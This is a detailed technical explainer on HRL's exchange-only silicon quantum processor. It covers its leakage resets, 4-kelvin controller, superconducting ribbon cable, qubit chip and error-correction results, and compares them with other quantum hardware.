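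If the field is slightly stronger at dot 1 than at dot 2, the states ↑↓ and ↓↑ drift out of phase, and the singlet gradually acquires some T₀. When the third electron points up, T₀ has a one-third probability of being in state 1 and a two-thirds probability of having a total spin of 3/2. If the drift continues until the phase is completely random, half of the original 0s remain, one sixth have become 1 and one third have leaked to spin 3/2. Weinstein and colleagues expect these proportions for an idle qubit.

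Andrews and colleagues deliberately made each pulse of their one-qubit gates up to 6% too strong or too weak. The total error per gate rose to 2%, but leakage stayed at about 0.15%, as expected if exchange preserves the total spin. The CNOT lacks this protection because its correct sequence takes the qubits through leaked states and back, so an inaccurate pulse can leave them in those states.

A leaked qubit is more troublesome than a flipped one. Its first two electrons are in a triplet, so it reads as 1. Swaps leave a state of total spin 3/2 unchanged, so one-qubit gates have no effect on it, and ordinary error-correcting codes are not designed to bring it back. It also does not return on its own, because the leaked and unleaked states of HRL's qubit have almost the same energy. A superconducting qubit that leaks to a higher energy level tends to fall back as it loses energy.

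Leakage can also spread between qubits. In the Fong–Wandzura gate, a leaked control qubit can make the target leak even if every pulse is perfect, but a leaked target does not make the control leak. Weinstein and colleagues demonstrated a gate of about 45 pulses that prevents this spread. It runs the basic sequence twice, with one-qubit gates in between, so that the unwanted effects of a leaked control cancel. The 2026 CNOT lacks this protection, and HRL relies on frequent resets instead.

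The reset has to lower the qubit's total spin from 3/2 to 1/2. Exchange preserves the total spin of all the electrons involved, so other electrons must absorb the difference of one unit. Fong and Wandzura published the first explicit sequence for this, which uses 30 pulses in 20 steps and a second, unleaked qubit as the helper. *A reset-if-leaked procedure for encoded spin qubits* (Langrock and DiVincenzo, 2020) showed that two helper electrons are enough. By then DiVincenzo had moved to Aachen and Jülich in Germany.

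The two helper electrons start as a singlet, with spin 0. If the qubit has leaked, the five electrons have a total spin of 3/2. A qubit of spin ½ and a triplet pair of spin 1 can also add up to 3/2, so exchange pulses can convert the first arrangement into the second. This returns the qubit to spin ½ and leaves the helpers with spin 1. If the qubit has not leaked, the total spin is ½, and the designers choose the pulses so that they leave the qubit unchanged. The same sequence works in both cases, so nobody needs to know beforehand whether the qubit has leaked.

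Langrock and DiVincenzo's shortest sequence has 14 pulses in nine steps. A version with 19 pulses also leaves the helpers in a triplet only if the qubit had leaked, so measuring them reveals the leak. HRL's 2026 processor uses 21 or 24 pulses, spread over 30 steps for the same reasons as in the CNOT.

The reset returns a leaked qubit to some combination of 0 and 1 but does not recover the lost information, so an error-correcting code then has to treat the result as an ordinary error. Noise in the reset pulses can also cause leakage in a qubit that had not leaked. Langrock and DiVincenzo point out that the reset is worthwhile only when the leakage that has built up is well above what the reset itself causes.

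HRL also tries to prevent leakage while qubits are idle. It swaps an idle qubit's three electrons in a repeating cycle, so that each spends the same time in each dot. All three then experience the same average field, which affects only the overall direction of the spin. The averaging works only if the field changes little during a cycle, so it doesn't cancel fast fluctuations.

### Three electrons or one

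DiVincenzo and colleagues estimated that their scheme would need three times as many devices and about ten times as many clock cycles. The clock-cycle estimate now looks low for two-qubit gates, because HRL's CNOT takes 37 exchange pulses, while a single-electron qubit can interact with its neighbour through one. For the CNOT to fail no more than once in 1,000 times, each pulse must contribute an error of less than 3 in 100,000 on average, assuming errors in different pulses are independent. Longer gates are also exposed to magnetic noise for more time, and the effect of that noise grows roughly with the square of the duration.

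In 2022, Weinstein and colleagues measured an error of 3.7% for their 28-pulse CNOT, while single-electron experiments they cite had already brought two-qubit gate errors below 1%. HRL has since reduced its average error to 0.3%, so needing many pulses makes good gates harder to achieve but does not rule them out.

Single-electron qubits have their own drawbacks, mostly in their one-qubit gates. Microwave control needs a strong, stable magnetic field. A signal meant for one qubit can disturb others nearby, and the controller must track each qubit's phase relative to the microwaves. Some designs add tiny magnets to the chip so that the field varies between dots, but these are hard to arrange in a large array. Fong and Wandzura noted in 2011 that rotating a single spin could also take a hundred times longer than an exchange gate. Two-electron qubits can work at almost zero field, but they still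 need the field to differ between their dots.

HRL's design avoids all of this and makes moving information fairly simple. The control system swaps two whole qubits by swapping their electrons, which took 15 pulses in the 2022 device. Most other types of qubit need three CNOTs for the same task.

Storing each qubit in three electrons therefore makes more sense for a large machine than for a two-qubit laboratory experiment, where bulky microwave equipment is not much of a drawback. The electronics for thousands or millions of qubits have to be small and use little power. HRL's pulses switch between two preset voltages, much like the signals in an ordinary digital chip, so a silicon controller can produce them inside the refrigerator.

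## The chip, cable and cold controller of HRL's processor

HRL posted the design of its processor in April 2026, and *Nature* published it on 29 July, six days after IBM signed the agreement to buy HRL. In *HRL demonstrates a silicon quantum processor that runs itself* (2026), HRL Laboratories presents the processor as a replacement for the racks of electronics that normally surround a quantum computer. The processor has three parts, all inside one commercial refrigerator. A silicon chip at the bottom holds the electrons, a controller at 4 kelvin produces the voltage pulses, and a superconducting ribbon cable connects the two.

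A CNOT starts as one line of a program on an ordinary computer. The controller turns it into 37 exchange pulses, and the cable carries them to the electrons. The result of a later measurement comes back as a tiny change in current.

### Where to put the control electronics

Control electronics at room temperature can use as much space and power as they need, but every signal requires its own cable into the refrigerator. *CMOS-based cryogenic control of silicon quantum circuits* (Xue, Patra and colleagues, 2020) cites a superconducting machine that needed more than 200 coaxial lines for 53 qubits. HRL's chip would need 150 fast lines for only 18 qubits, because each qubit has several electrodes.

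Electronics right beside the qubits would need only very short wires, but the refrigerator can remove very little heat there, typically 10 microwatts at 0.02 kelvin according to Xue and colleagues. Thermodynamics makes this hard to improve. In a room at 300 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin, and about 3,000 watts to remove it at 0.1 kelvin.

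In *Spin Qubits with Scalable milli-kelvin CMOS Control*, Bartee, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) ran a control chip with about 100,000 transistors 3 millimetres from two single-electron qubits. The accuracy of one-qubit gates fell by only 0.07%, probably because the chip warmed the qubits slightly. Each output used about 20 nanowatts for every million pulses per second, so 150 outputs pulsing 25 million times a second would add 75 microwatts to the chip's fixed consumption of some tens of microwatts. The total is well below the milliwatt or so that a refrigerator can remove at 0.1 kelvin.

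However, Bartee and colleagues' chip drove only two electrodes and relied on room-temperature equipment for its voltage levels and pulse timing. HRL's controller generates both the levels and the timing itself and uses up to 3.5 watts, 3,500 times the cooling power available to Bartee and colleagues. HRL therefore placed the controller at 4 kelvin, where the company estimates that its refrigerator can remove about 6 watts of the controller's heat.

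Xue and colleagues had already shown that electronics at about this temperature need not make gates less accurate. They tested Intel's Horse Ridge chip, which worked at 3 kelvin and produced microwave pulses for two single-electron qubits. One-qubit gates succeeded 99.69% of the time with Horse Ridge and 99.71% with room-temperature instruments, a difference within the measurement error. But each of the chip's four transmitters used up to 384 milliwatts, most of it to compute the microwave signals digitally. HRL's qubits need no microwaves, so its controller can omit that circuitry.

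Bartee and colleagues object that electronics at 4 kelvin still need too many cables to the qubits. Electrical noise is also a problem. In HRL Laboratories' *HRL demonstrates a silicon quantum processing unit that runs error correction*, Matthew Reed, who led HRL's technical work, calls spin qubits "among the world's best broadband electrical noise sensors". HRL had to design the controller's outputs and the cable to solve both problems.

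### From a program to a voltage pulse

HRL's software first looks up each gate in a library of pulse sequences. It then adds the swaps that protect idle qubits, translates the result into machine code and loads the code into the controller, which can run the program without outside instructions. The controller's memory holds only 6,144 instructions, but programs can repeat them in loops. One run of an error-correction experiment in *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* used 335,422 exchange pulses.

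The controller measures 21 by 19 millimetres and has about 70 million transistors. A commercial foundry makes it with a 130-nanometre process, which was state of the art for ordinary processors in the early 2000s. Six independent circuits called sequencers read the instructions at a clock speed of up to 250 megahertz, or one tick every 4 nanoseconds. HRL usually spaces pulses 20 nanoseconds apart, which is five ticks at full speed.

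At each tick, a sequencer sends a memory address to the outputs it controls. Each output has its own memory of up to 512 commands, and the address selects one of them. The command specifies a voltage or the length of a pulse. Any output can be assigned to any sequencer, which helps when a defect on the qubit chip forces HRL to arrange the qubits differently.

To perform a half swap between two neighbouring electrons, one of the steps in a CNOT, the controller pulses three electrodes, one above each dot and one above the barrier between them. It holds two voltages ready for each electrode, one for idling and one for the pulse. A pulse generator switches all three to their pulse voltages within about 0.15 nanoseconds, waits, and switches them back. Changing the three voltages together lowers the barrier without favouring either dot, which makes the exchange interaction less sensitive to electrical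 noise.

The controller can set the pulse length between 0.4 and 6 nanoseconds in steps of about a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond. With an exchange strength J/h of 100 megahertz, a half swap takes 2.5 nanoseconds, so one step changes it by 0.04%. The voltages come from 366 digital-to-analogue converters, which turn numbers into voltages between 0 and 1 volt in steps of less than 10 microvolts.

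The controller used 2.8 watts when it ran a benchmark on one qubit. The digital circuits used 0.8 watts, and the circuits that produce the voltages and pulses used the other 2 watts. The 3.5-watt figure is HRL's estimate for all six sequencers running such benchmarks at once.

### A cable that conducts signals but little heat

The pulse then enters the ribbon cable, which has 296 lines side by side in a strip about 1 centimetre wide and typically 6 centimetres long. The processor needs 185 of them, 150 for signals that change during a program and 35 for fixed voltages. Each line is a niobium wire a few thousandths of a millimetre across, surrounded by plastic insulation and then more niobium, like a miniature coaxial cable. The outer niobium shields the lines from each other, so at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, less than one ten-thousandth of the voltage on one line appears on another.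 A 100-millivolt pulse therefore disturbs neighbouring lines by less than 10 microvolts.

The cable's superconducting lines conduct little heat because they are very thin and their electrons form pairs, which carry current without carrying heat as the electrons in an ordinary metal do. The whole cable conducts less than 10 microwatts from the controller's level of the refrigerator to the qubits, although the controller produces up to 350,000 times as much heat. A copper frame carries the controller's heat directly to the refrigerator's 4-kelvin plate. Without the frame, the warm end of the cable could exceed 8.5 kelvin and stop superconducting.

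The electrodes on the qubit chip draw almost no current, so each pulse reflects off them and returns to the controller about 3 nanoseconds after it left. The controller's outputs match the cable's 50-ohm impedance and absorb most of this reflection. Any remainder can distort the next pulse, which is one reason HRL sends pulses at a slow, regular rate.

HRL makes the cables on 150-millimetre silicon wafers. Spring contacts at both ends let it replace the cable, controller or qubit chip separately.

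### Fifty-four dots on three rails

The qubit chip has three parallel rows, or rails, of 18 dots each. (IBM Research's history of the laboratory gives the total as 56, but the processor paper gives 54.) At three dots per qubit, the chip can hold up to 18 qubits in a grid of three rows and six columns. HRL chooses which dots to group into qubits and can avoid a faulty dot, though the chip may then hold fewer qubits.

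The paper's inventory of the controller's outputs shows what the 150 changing signals do:

| Position of the electrodes | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Above the dots | 54 | Hold the electrons in place |
| Between neighbouring dots on a rail | 51 | Control exchange within a qubit or with the next qubit on the rail |
| Between rails | 12 | Control exchange with a qubit on another rail |
| Between the dots and electron reservoirs | 12 | Let electrons in and out |
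| At the sensors and readout sites | 21 | Prepare and measure qubits |

The rails need only 12 connections between them, one for each pair of qubits directly above and below each other. Together with the 15 places where neighbouring qubits on the same rail meet, these connections link every qubit to its nearest neighbours in the grid. HRL can make more distant qubits interact by swapping their states along the rails.

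### Silicon layers and valley splitting

The silicon layer that holds the electrons sits between layers of silicon-germanium, in which 25 to 35% of the atoms are germanium. Atoms in silicon-germanium are further apart than in pure silicon, so the silicon layer stretches to match. The stretching lowers the energy of electrons in the silicon, which keeps them there.

HRL purifies its silicon and germanium to remove the isotopes with magnetic nuclei, silicon-29 (4.7% of natural silicon) and germanium-73 (7.8% of natural germanium). An earlier HRL device, described in *Two-dimensional Si spin qubit arrays with multilevel interconnects* (2025), had 0.08% silicon-29 in its silicon layer but natural silicon and germanium in the layers around it. An electron's wave function extends slightly into those layers, so the nuclei there also disturb its spin. For the 2026 chip, HRL removed germanium-73 as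 well. The remaining magnetic nuclei still limit how long neighbouring spins stay in step to about 20 microseconds, roughly 20 times the duration of a CNOT.

Silicon has another property that purification does not help with. An electron in bulk silicon has six states of lowest energy, called valleys, which differ in the direction of the electron's momentum. Stretching the silicon layer and confining the electron in it raise the energy of four of them. The other two stay close in energy, and the difference between them is called the valley splitting.

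A small valley splitting can ruin HRL's readout, which relies on triplet pairs of electrons not sharing a dot. A pair can share one if an electron moves to the other valley. When the splitting is small, this takes very little energy, so a 1 can be misread as a 0. *Increasing valley splitting in Si/SiGe by practically achievable heterostructure profiles* (2026) lists leakage and unpredictable exchange strengths among the other consequences.

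The valley splitting depends on how sharply the germanium concentration varies over about a third of a nanometre, little more than the distance between neighbouring atoms. Germanium atoms settle at random positions, so the splitting differs from dot to dot, and a large chip is likely to have some bad dots. *Optimization of Si/SiGe Heterostructures for Large and Robust Valley Splitting* (2025) calls this a major bottleneck in building larger silicon processors.

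Splittings in such chips typically range from tens to a few hundred microelectronvolts. The electrons in HRL's processor have an average temperature of 0.15 kelvin, which corresponds to a thermal energy of 13 microelectronvolts, so the smallest splittings leave little margin. HRL reports splittings of more than 1,000 microelectronvolts across entire wafers.

HRL measured the valley splitting in individual dots by changing the voltages on neighbouring electrodes. This alters a dot's shape, which shifts most of an electron's energy levels but hardly affects the valley splitting. Two examples gave 1,040 and 1,810 microelectronvolts. HRL concedes that valley levels can be hard to tell apart from the others, but it saw no excited state below 1,000 microelectronvolts. A separate method, based on the silicon layer's electrical resistance in a strong magnetic field, gave about 2,000.

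The readout of HRL's qubits indirectly supports its claim. In nine chips, the energy needed to excite a pair of electrons in one dot had a median of about 200 microelectronvolts, as HRL's simulations predict if the dot's shape sets the limit. Small valley splittings would have lowered that energy. A map of valley splittings across a wafer would be the most direct evidence, but HRL did not publish one.

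HRL has not disclosed how it designed the silicon layer. *Silicon-Germanium Heterostructures with Enhanced Valley Splitting for Spin Qubits* (2026) proposes combining a very thin silicon layer, a pure germanium cap and a narrow germanium spike to get large valley splittings. It also warns that germanium inside the silicon layer can make the dots less regular and couple an electron's spin more strongly to its motion. The silicon layer in HRL's earlier device was only 3 nanometres thick, but the new one may differ.

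### How HRL makes the qubit chip

HRL exposes a 200-millimetre silicon wafer to gases that deposit silicon and germanium on it. It grows a base of silicon-germanium, polishes the surface flat, and adds the lower barrier, the silicon layer and the upper barrier. It then implants phosphorus where contacts must reach the electrons, and argon where the layers must not conduct.

HRL uses an electron beam to pattern the finest electrodes, which repeat every 70 nanometres. The beam is precise and the pattern is easy to change, but it writes only one small part at a time. For the coarser layers, HRL uses optical lithography, which is much faster because it projects a pattern onto a whole area at once.

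Wiring the middle rail is difficult because the outer rails block the way to the edge of the chip. HRL therefore runs the wires above the electrodes and connects the two with vertical metal plugs, an approach it introduced in *A flexible design platform for Si/SiGe exchange-only qubits with low disorder* (2021). The 2026 chip has three levels of fine tungsten wiring. To make each one, HRL etches trenches and holes in silicon dioxide, fills them with tungsten and polishes away the excess. Three coarser levels, mostly of niobium, spread the wires out to contact pads.

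HRL tests the wiring of each chip at room temperature, adds indium bumps to the pads and cuts up the wafer. It then takes the chips that passed and mounts them face down on a package that connects to the rest of the processor.

### The way back to room temperature

During readout, a sensor dot conducts more or less current depending on whether the qubit's first two electrons have moved into the same dot. In the newest version of the system, an amplifier at 4 kelvin strengthens this current. The amplifier sits directly below the qubit chip's circuit board because a longer wire would add noise. Room-temperature electronics outside the refrigerator then convert the signal into a number and compare it with a threshold to determine whether the result is 0 or 1.

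The chip has six places for sensors, but HRL found them too far from the qubits. HRL instead used dots on the nearest rail as sensors and filled some of the dots around them with electrons, so those dots could no longer hold qubits. HRL expects a new electrode layout to make this unnecessary. Its experiments used at most seven qubits at a time.

Room-temperature equipment also supplies the power, the clock signal, reference voltages for the controller and the 35 fixed voltages for the qubit chip. Before a program can run, software on this equipment has to find suitable voltages for every electrode, because no two dots are exactly alike. Neural networks trained on thousands of hand-labelled measurements help the software detect when each dot holds one electron.

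HRL Laboratories overstates the result when it says in its headline that "all its control electronics" are inside the refrigerator. The controller there generates every control signal that changes during a program, and these signals would otherwise need the most demanding cables. But the fixed voltages still come from outside, and the readout signals are still converted there, though HRL plans to move the conversion into the refrigerator.

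The controller also ran a fixed program during the error-correction experiments, without reacting to measurement results. HRL worked out the errors afterwards from the recorded results. This is enough to test how well a code protects stored information, but a general-purpose quantum computer must choose some later gates based on earlier measurements. The controller already has inputs for this, which let external electronics make a running program branch.

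## What HRL's experiments measured

HRL tested its processor first on single gates, then on a code that protects an ordinary bit, and finally on a code that protects two qubits. The average CNOT error was about one-twelfth of that in HRL's 2022 device, and adding qubits to the code for an ordinary bit cut that code's error rate almost fivefold. These figures come from the April version of *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit*, and HRL repeated the main ones in July.

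### How accurate the gates are

HRL's one-qubit gates fail about once in 5,000 uses. The readout is wrong more often than that, so reading the qubit after a single gate cannot reveal the gate's error. HRL therefore used randomized benchmarking, which lets the errors of many gates accumulate. The controller prepares a 0, applies n random gates, and then applies a final gate that should undo them. Without errors, the qubit would always read 0. With errors, the excess of 0s over 1s shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average error per gate is calculated from p. Readout errors lower this excess at every n but do not change how fast it shrinks as n grows.

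HRL's variant, blind randomized benchmarking, also measures leakage. The last gate returns the qubit to 0 in some sequences and leaves it in 1 in others. Ordinary errors push the results of both groups towards an even mix of 0s and 1s. A leaked qubit reads as 1 in either group, so leakage reduces the overall share of 0s.

To isolate the CNOT's error, HRL inserted a CNOT after every random gate, measured how much faster the curve fell, and subtracted the error of the random gates. The mean error was 2×10⁻⁴ for one-qubit gates and 3×10⁻³ for CNOTs. HRL's best reproducible CNOT error was 9×10⁻⁴. PostQuantum's *HRL Built a Silicon Quantum Processor That Controls Itself Inside the Cryostat* (2026), an analysis by the consultant Marin Ivezic, gives a slightly higher mean CNOT error of 3.5×10⁻³.

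A one-qubit gate takes four exchange pulses, with an average error of 5×10⁻⁵ per pulse. A CNOT takes 37 pulses, with an average error of 8×10⁻⁵ per pulse. The CNOT's total error is fifteen times that of a one-qubit gate, mainly because it needs nine times as many pulses. The best CNOT had an error of about 2.4×10⁻⁵ per pulse. These per-pulse figures are only averages, since the errors of successive pulses can add up or cancel.

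The subtraction becomes unreliable for the best gates. In one run, the inserted CNOTs seemed to have less than a fifth of the random gates' error, and their leakage came out higher than their total error, which is impossible. HRL's explanation is that the regular rhythm of the CNOT's pulses made the random gates around it more accurate. If so, the method could also understate the error of other CNOTs, but probably not by much, because the random two-qubit gates in that run usually contained a CNOT themselves and still failed only about once in 200 times.

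### Where the remaining error comes from

In HRL's 2022 device, magnetic noise from atomic nuclei caused most of the CNOT error. The new chip is much less noisy. HRL measured this on a similar chip connected to room-temperature electronics that can control nine dots at a time. Two neighbouring electrons stayed in phase for a median of 19.3 microseconds, compared with about 3.5 microseconds in 2022. They could also exchange spins a median of 674 times before electrical noise reduced this oscillation to 37% of its original size.

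Weinstein and colleagues estimated the magnetic error of an idle qubit as (t/T)², where t is the waiting time and T is how long the spins stay in phase. Over the 0.9 microseconds that a CNOT takes, this error would be 6.6% with the old value of T and 0.2% with the new one. The CNOT's swaps average out some of it. In HRL's simulations, magnetic and electrical noise on the chip together add only 0.02 percentage points to the CNOT error, which HRL measured at 0.3%.

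HRL attributes most of the remaining error to steady differences in magnetic field between dots and to pulses that turn the spins slightly too far or not far enough, depending on which pulses came before. If every pulse were a full swap and its error came only from its length, an error of 8×10⁻⁵ would mean that pulses were typically about 0.6% too long or too short. The random variation in the controller's pulse lengths is below 0.08%, so timing noise is too small to explain the error.

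HRL suspects imperfections inside the controller, partly because its model of the cable and wiring produced too little error at the usual 20 nanoseconds between pulses. The errors also looked repeatable rather than random, but HRL could not calculate them from the controller's design, so it added an artificial term to its simulations. This term makes the pulses on each pair of dots too strong or too weak by a random amount, typically 1.5%. In a simulation of a four-qubit experiment, it caused about 80% of the errors that the code's checks picked up.

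PostQuantum calls the fitted term a fudge factor but finds the overall picture encouraging, because engineers can usually improve signals and calibration without new physics. The measurements of the chip support that view. However, the term gives only the size of the missing error, not its cause. HRL's simulations that include the term produce too many errors that affect several checks at once, so the real fault probably has a different form from the one HRL assumed.

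### Protecting one bit with five qubits

Even with accurate gates, error correction can fail if new errors appear when many qubits operate together. HRL looked for such errors with a repetition code, which stores 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. The code corrects only bit flips, so it needs far fewer qubits than a full quantum code of the same distance.

The experiment used seven qubits: five data qubits to hold the bit and two check qubits to test whether neighbouring data qubits agreed. In every round, each check qubit did two of the four checks, and the controller then reset any data qubit that had leaked. HRL ran between 1 and 200 rounds and repeated each length 50,000 times. Afterwards, it used a simple decoder program to infer from the checks which qubits had flipped.

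With all five data qubits, a distance-5 code, the logical error rate was 5.0×10⁻³ per round. HRL also analysed groups of three data qubits from the same runs, which form distance-3 codes, and found an average of 2.3×10⁻². The larger code was therefore better by a factor of 4.7. If errors in different rounds are independent, the stored bit is wrong after n rounds with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2

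where ε is the error rate per round. After 10 rounds, this gives 19% for distance 3 and 5% for distance 5. After 200 rounds, it gives 43% even for distance 5, little better than tossing a coin. The long runs are useful as a test of whether the processor keeps working steadily, which it has to do long before it can store anything for long.

HRL's timing data imply that each round took about 85 microseconds. Each round contained about 1,680 exchange pulses, which would take only 34 microseconds even if the controller sent them one after another, so most of the time probably went to preparing and reading qubits. Google's Willow, a superconducting processor from 2024, completes a round of error correction in about 1.1 microseconds.

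In a separate experiment, HRL chose four qubits that worked especially well as a distance-3 code. Their logical error rate was 3.2×10⁻³, lower than that of the distance-5 code, which has two more data qubits. HRL used a better decoder for the smaller code, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. It still suggests that the choice of qubits mattered about as much as a step in code distance, and that the factor of 4.7 depends partly on how poorly the average group of three performed.

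The four-qubit experiment also tested the leakage resets. HRL counted how often a check gave a different result from the round before, which indicates an error between the two rounds. This fraction stayed constant from round to round with resets but kept growing without them, as expected if leaked qubits accumulate. A simulation based on the measured errors of individual gates and readouts predicted the logical error rate to within 15%. This is better evidence that HRL understands the processor than the simulations with the fitted term, because gate errors measured separately predicted how the whole code behaved.

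### Unexplained bursts of errors

When the processor ran the checks continuously in the distance-5 experiment, three of the four sometimes became much less reliable at the same time, while the fourth hardly changed. HRL did not see this problem in its other codes. The episodes lasted 14 milliseconds on average, or 164 rounds, so one could spoil most of a 200-round run.

HRL suspects that faulty readings caused the bursts, because one of its two qubit readout sites was unreliable, but it has not found the cause. In one set of 50,000 two-round runs, it excluded the roughly 3% that contained a burst. Errors involving many checks at once then became rarer, but an unexplained link between two of the checks remained. A code of any size can fail if a burst causes more errors than it can correct, so HRL needs to find out whether the cause is one bad readout site or something that would also affect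 a larger chip.

### What a factor of 4.7 would imply

If the logical error rate kept falling by a factor of 4.7 each time the distance increased by two, the code would need distance 29 to reach an error rate of 1 in 10 billion. That rate is 50 million times lower than the 5.0×10⁻³ at distance 5. Eleven increases would lower the rate by a factor of about 25 million and twelve by more than 100 million, so the distance would have to be 5 + 2 × 12 = 29.

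This calculation is only an illustration, because HRL measured a single step, from 3 to 5, and its data don't show that later steps would be as large. A code for quantum information would also improve more slowly, because it has to catch phase flips as well, and each check typically involves four data qubits instead of two. On Google's Willow chip, a repetition code improved about eightfold per step, while a surface code improved 2.14-fold.

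Google also extended its repetition code to distance 29, where rare bursts of errors, about one in every 3 billion rounds, kept the logical error rate from falling further. Bursts were far more common in HRL's distance-5 experiment, so unless HRL removes them, its logical error rate could stop falling at a much smaller distance.

### Detecting errors in two logical qubits

HRL's last experiment used the 4,2,2 code, a code for quantum information. It is named for its four physical qubits, the two logical qubits they encode, and its code distance of 2, which is enough to detect a single error but not to correct it. For example, logical 00 is (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2, and logical 11 is (|0110⟩ + |1001⟩)/√2.

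One check tests whether the number of 1s is even, which a single bit flip would change. The other tests whether the state stays the same when all four qubits flip, which it won't if a phase flip has turned the plus sign into a minus. HRL used a fifth qubit for both checks. An error in that qubit halfway through a check can spread to two data qubits and change the logical state without triggering either check. HRL used a sixth qubit, called a flag, to detect such errors.

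HRL ran the code on a slightly improved version of the processor. It prepared four starting states, two sensitive to bit flips and two to phase flips, and ran each one 10,000 times. Every run had three rounds of checks and a final measurement of the data qubits. HRL discarded a run if the flag went off, if a check changed its result, or if the final measurement was inconsistent with the checks.

About 77% of the runs failed at least one of these tests. Discarding those runs removed most of the errors and raised the share of runs whose final readings matched the prepared state from 59% to 95%. Two of the 16 possible patterns are correct for each starting state, so random readings would match 12.5% of the time.

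Discarding runs works for a short experiment but not for a long computation. If the same share of runs is lost in every round, that share is about 39%, and fewer than 1 in 100 runs would survive ten rounds. PostQuantum points out that Google's surface-code experiments keep all their runs. However, discarding runs is how a code that can only detect errors is meant to be used.

Errors in the two-qubit gates and readout do not fully account for so many discarded runs. Three rounds contain 36 two-qubit gates, and with an error of 0.3% each, at least one would fail in about 10% of runs. HRL put the readout error in this experiment at 1.2% at best, so the 16 readings would spoil about 18%. Together these errors would leave almost three quarters of the runs intact. The other losses presumably came from the many swaps, the leakage resets, and waiting, since HRL performed the operations one at a time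 while the other qubits sat idle.

HRL's simulation reproduced the share of accepted runs and their accuracy, but this match is weaker evidence for the simulation than the match for the four-qubit repetition code. The refrigerator warmed up unexpectedly before HRL had measured all the noise on the chip, so HRL used a cautious guess for the electrical noise. It then adjusted the artificial pulse error to 0.9%, the value that gave the right number of triggered checks. The data showed no sign of unexpected errors that trigger several checks at once, although 10,000 runs cannot reveal events much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

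### What HRL has not yet shown

HRL's repetition code corrected errors in an ordinary bit, and its 4,2,2 code detected errors in logical qubits without correcting them, so none of HRL's codes corrected errors in quantum information. HRL also did not perform a gate on a logical qubit. Another group has already done so in silicon, as HRL acknowledges in its paper. The cryogenic controller ran the checks but not the decoding, although HRL describes the work as the first error correction "executed entirely by a cryogenic controller".

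HRL has not operated more than seven of the 18 qubits together. Pairs of qubits worked well in the benchmarks, and small groups worked well in the codes, but crosstalk and faulty connections could cause more problems in larger groups. Natalia Ares, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, cautions in Nature Asia's press release *Quantum computing* (2026) that it remains to be seen whether silicon quantum processors will repeat the rise of conventional chips.

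*Exchange-only qubit stabilized by a single-spin qubit*, posted in August 2026, finds that researchers have done only limited work combining exchange-only qubits with error detection or correction. It proposes a surface code in which exchange-only qubits serve as both the data and the check qubits, and electrons travel between them. HRL could try a small surface code without moving electrons, because its chip already connects neighbouring qubits in a grid. A distance-3 surface code normally takes 17 qubits. The chip can in theory hold 18, but HRL has used at most seven at once.

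### How the results compare with other processors

HRL describes its gates as ten times more accurate than those of earlier exchange-only qubits. This is fair for the CNOT, but the one-qubit error fell only by a factor of about 5.5, from 1.1×10⁻³ to 2×10⁻⁴. The older CNOT measurement also did not properly separate leakage from other errors, so the tenfold figure for that gate is approximate.

The Australian company Diraq, which makes single-electron qubits, has exceeded 99% accuracy with qubits from an industrial 300-millimetre production line, according to the preprint *A 300 mm foundry silicon spin qubit unit cell* (2024) and the description of the later *Nature* version in Diraq's *All papers*. Another Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, stores its qubits in phosphorus atoms placed in silicon. According to PostQuantum, the company's 11-qubit processor links two groups of atoms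 13 nanometres apart, and all its gates have accuracies between 99.1% and 99.9%.

| Processor | Type of qubit | Two-qubit gate error | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL, 2022 | Exchange-only | 3.7% | CNOT on the device's only pair of qubits | Weinstein and colleagues |
| HRL, 2026 | Exchange-only | 0.3% on average, 0.09% at best | CNOTs on several pairs, with leakage included | *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* |
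| Diraq | Single electrons in silicon | Below 1% | Small test devices from a foundry | Diraq |
| Silicon Quantum Computing | Phosphorus atoms in silicon | 0.1 to 0.9% | Range for all gates, including one-qubit gates | PostQuantum |
| Google Willow, 2024 | Superconducting | 0.33% on average | Gates running at the same time across the chip | Google |

HRL's average is close to Willow's, even though HRL's gate is made of 37 pulses. But Google measured its gates while others were running across a chip of 105 qubits, which is a harder test than benchmarking individual pairs. HRL found that its CNOTs became slightly less accurate when the controller also protected all the other qubits with swaps. It has not published the accuracy of its CNOTs when many run at once.

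The gap is wider in error correction. Willow's surface code kept improving up to distance 7, with 101 qubits in use. IBM's Heron chips have also benefited from larger surface codes, although their layout was not designed for them (Ivezic, 2026, *Surface Code Scaling on IBM Heavy-Hex Heron Processors*). *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a full quantum code on Quantinuum's Helios processor, which stores qubits in electrically trapped atoms, improved about twelvefold per step on average. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) gives the lowest failure rate on Helios as 0.0005%. HRL's factor of 4.7 is larger than Willow's 2.14 and smaller than Helios's average of about 12, but neither comparison means much, because HRL's code had only one type of error to correct.

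Other silicon laboratories have not run a large quantum code either. *Nature* published HRL's paper in the same issue as one by Brennan Undseth and colleagues at Delft, first posted as *Weight-four parity checks with silicon spin qubits* (2026). The Delft group moved one electron about 1.2 micrometres back and forth between four stationary qubits and used it to check all four together, the type of check a surface code requires. They also entangled five qubits, a record for spin qubits in quantum dots. HRL repeated its four-qubit checks and reset leaked qubits between rounds, while Delft showed a way to connect qubits that are not neighbours. NCCR SPIN, a Swiss research centre for spin qubits, concludes in *Quantum silicon is making waves* that no single experiment determines which type of quantum computer will succeed, but that spin qubits have become much harder to overlook.

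## What stands between 18 qubits and a large machine

HRL wants to build a useful fault-tolerant computer that fits inside one refrigerator. *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* calls HRL's cold controller, low-noise qubits and superconducting cable "a practical foundation" for such a machine "in a single, commercial cryostat". Thaddeus Ladd concludes in *The Path to the Silicon Qubit Microchip*, an HRL conference abstract, that exchange-only qubits have a path to millions of qubits per chip. HRL concedes that it still needs cables and chip wiring that are practical to manufacture, controllers that use less power per qubit, more uniform dots, and an overall architecture that suits exchange-only qubits.

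PostQuantum cites an estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take about 1,400 logical qubits and roughly a million physical ones, so a million physical qubits is a reasonable size for testing the claim. Such estimates usually assume a gate error of 0.1%. HRL has met that figure with its best CNOT, but its average CNOT error is 0.3%.

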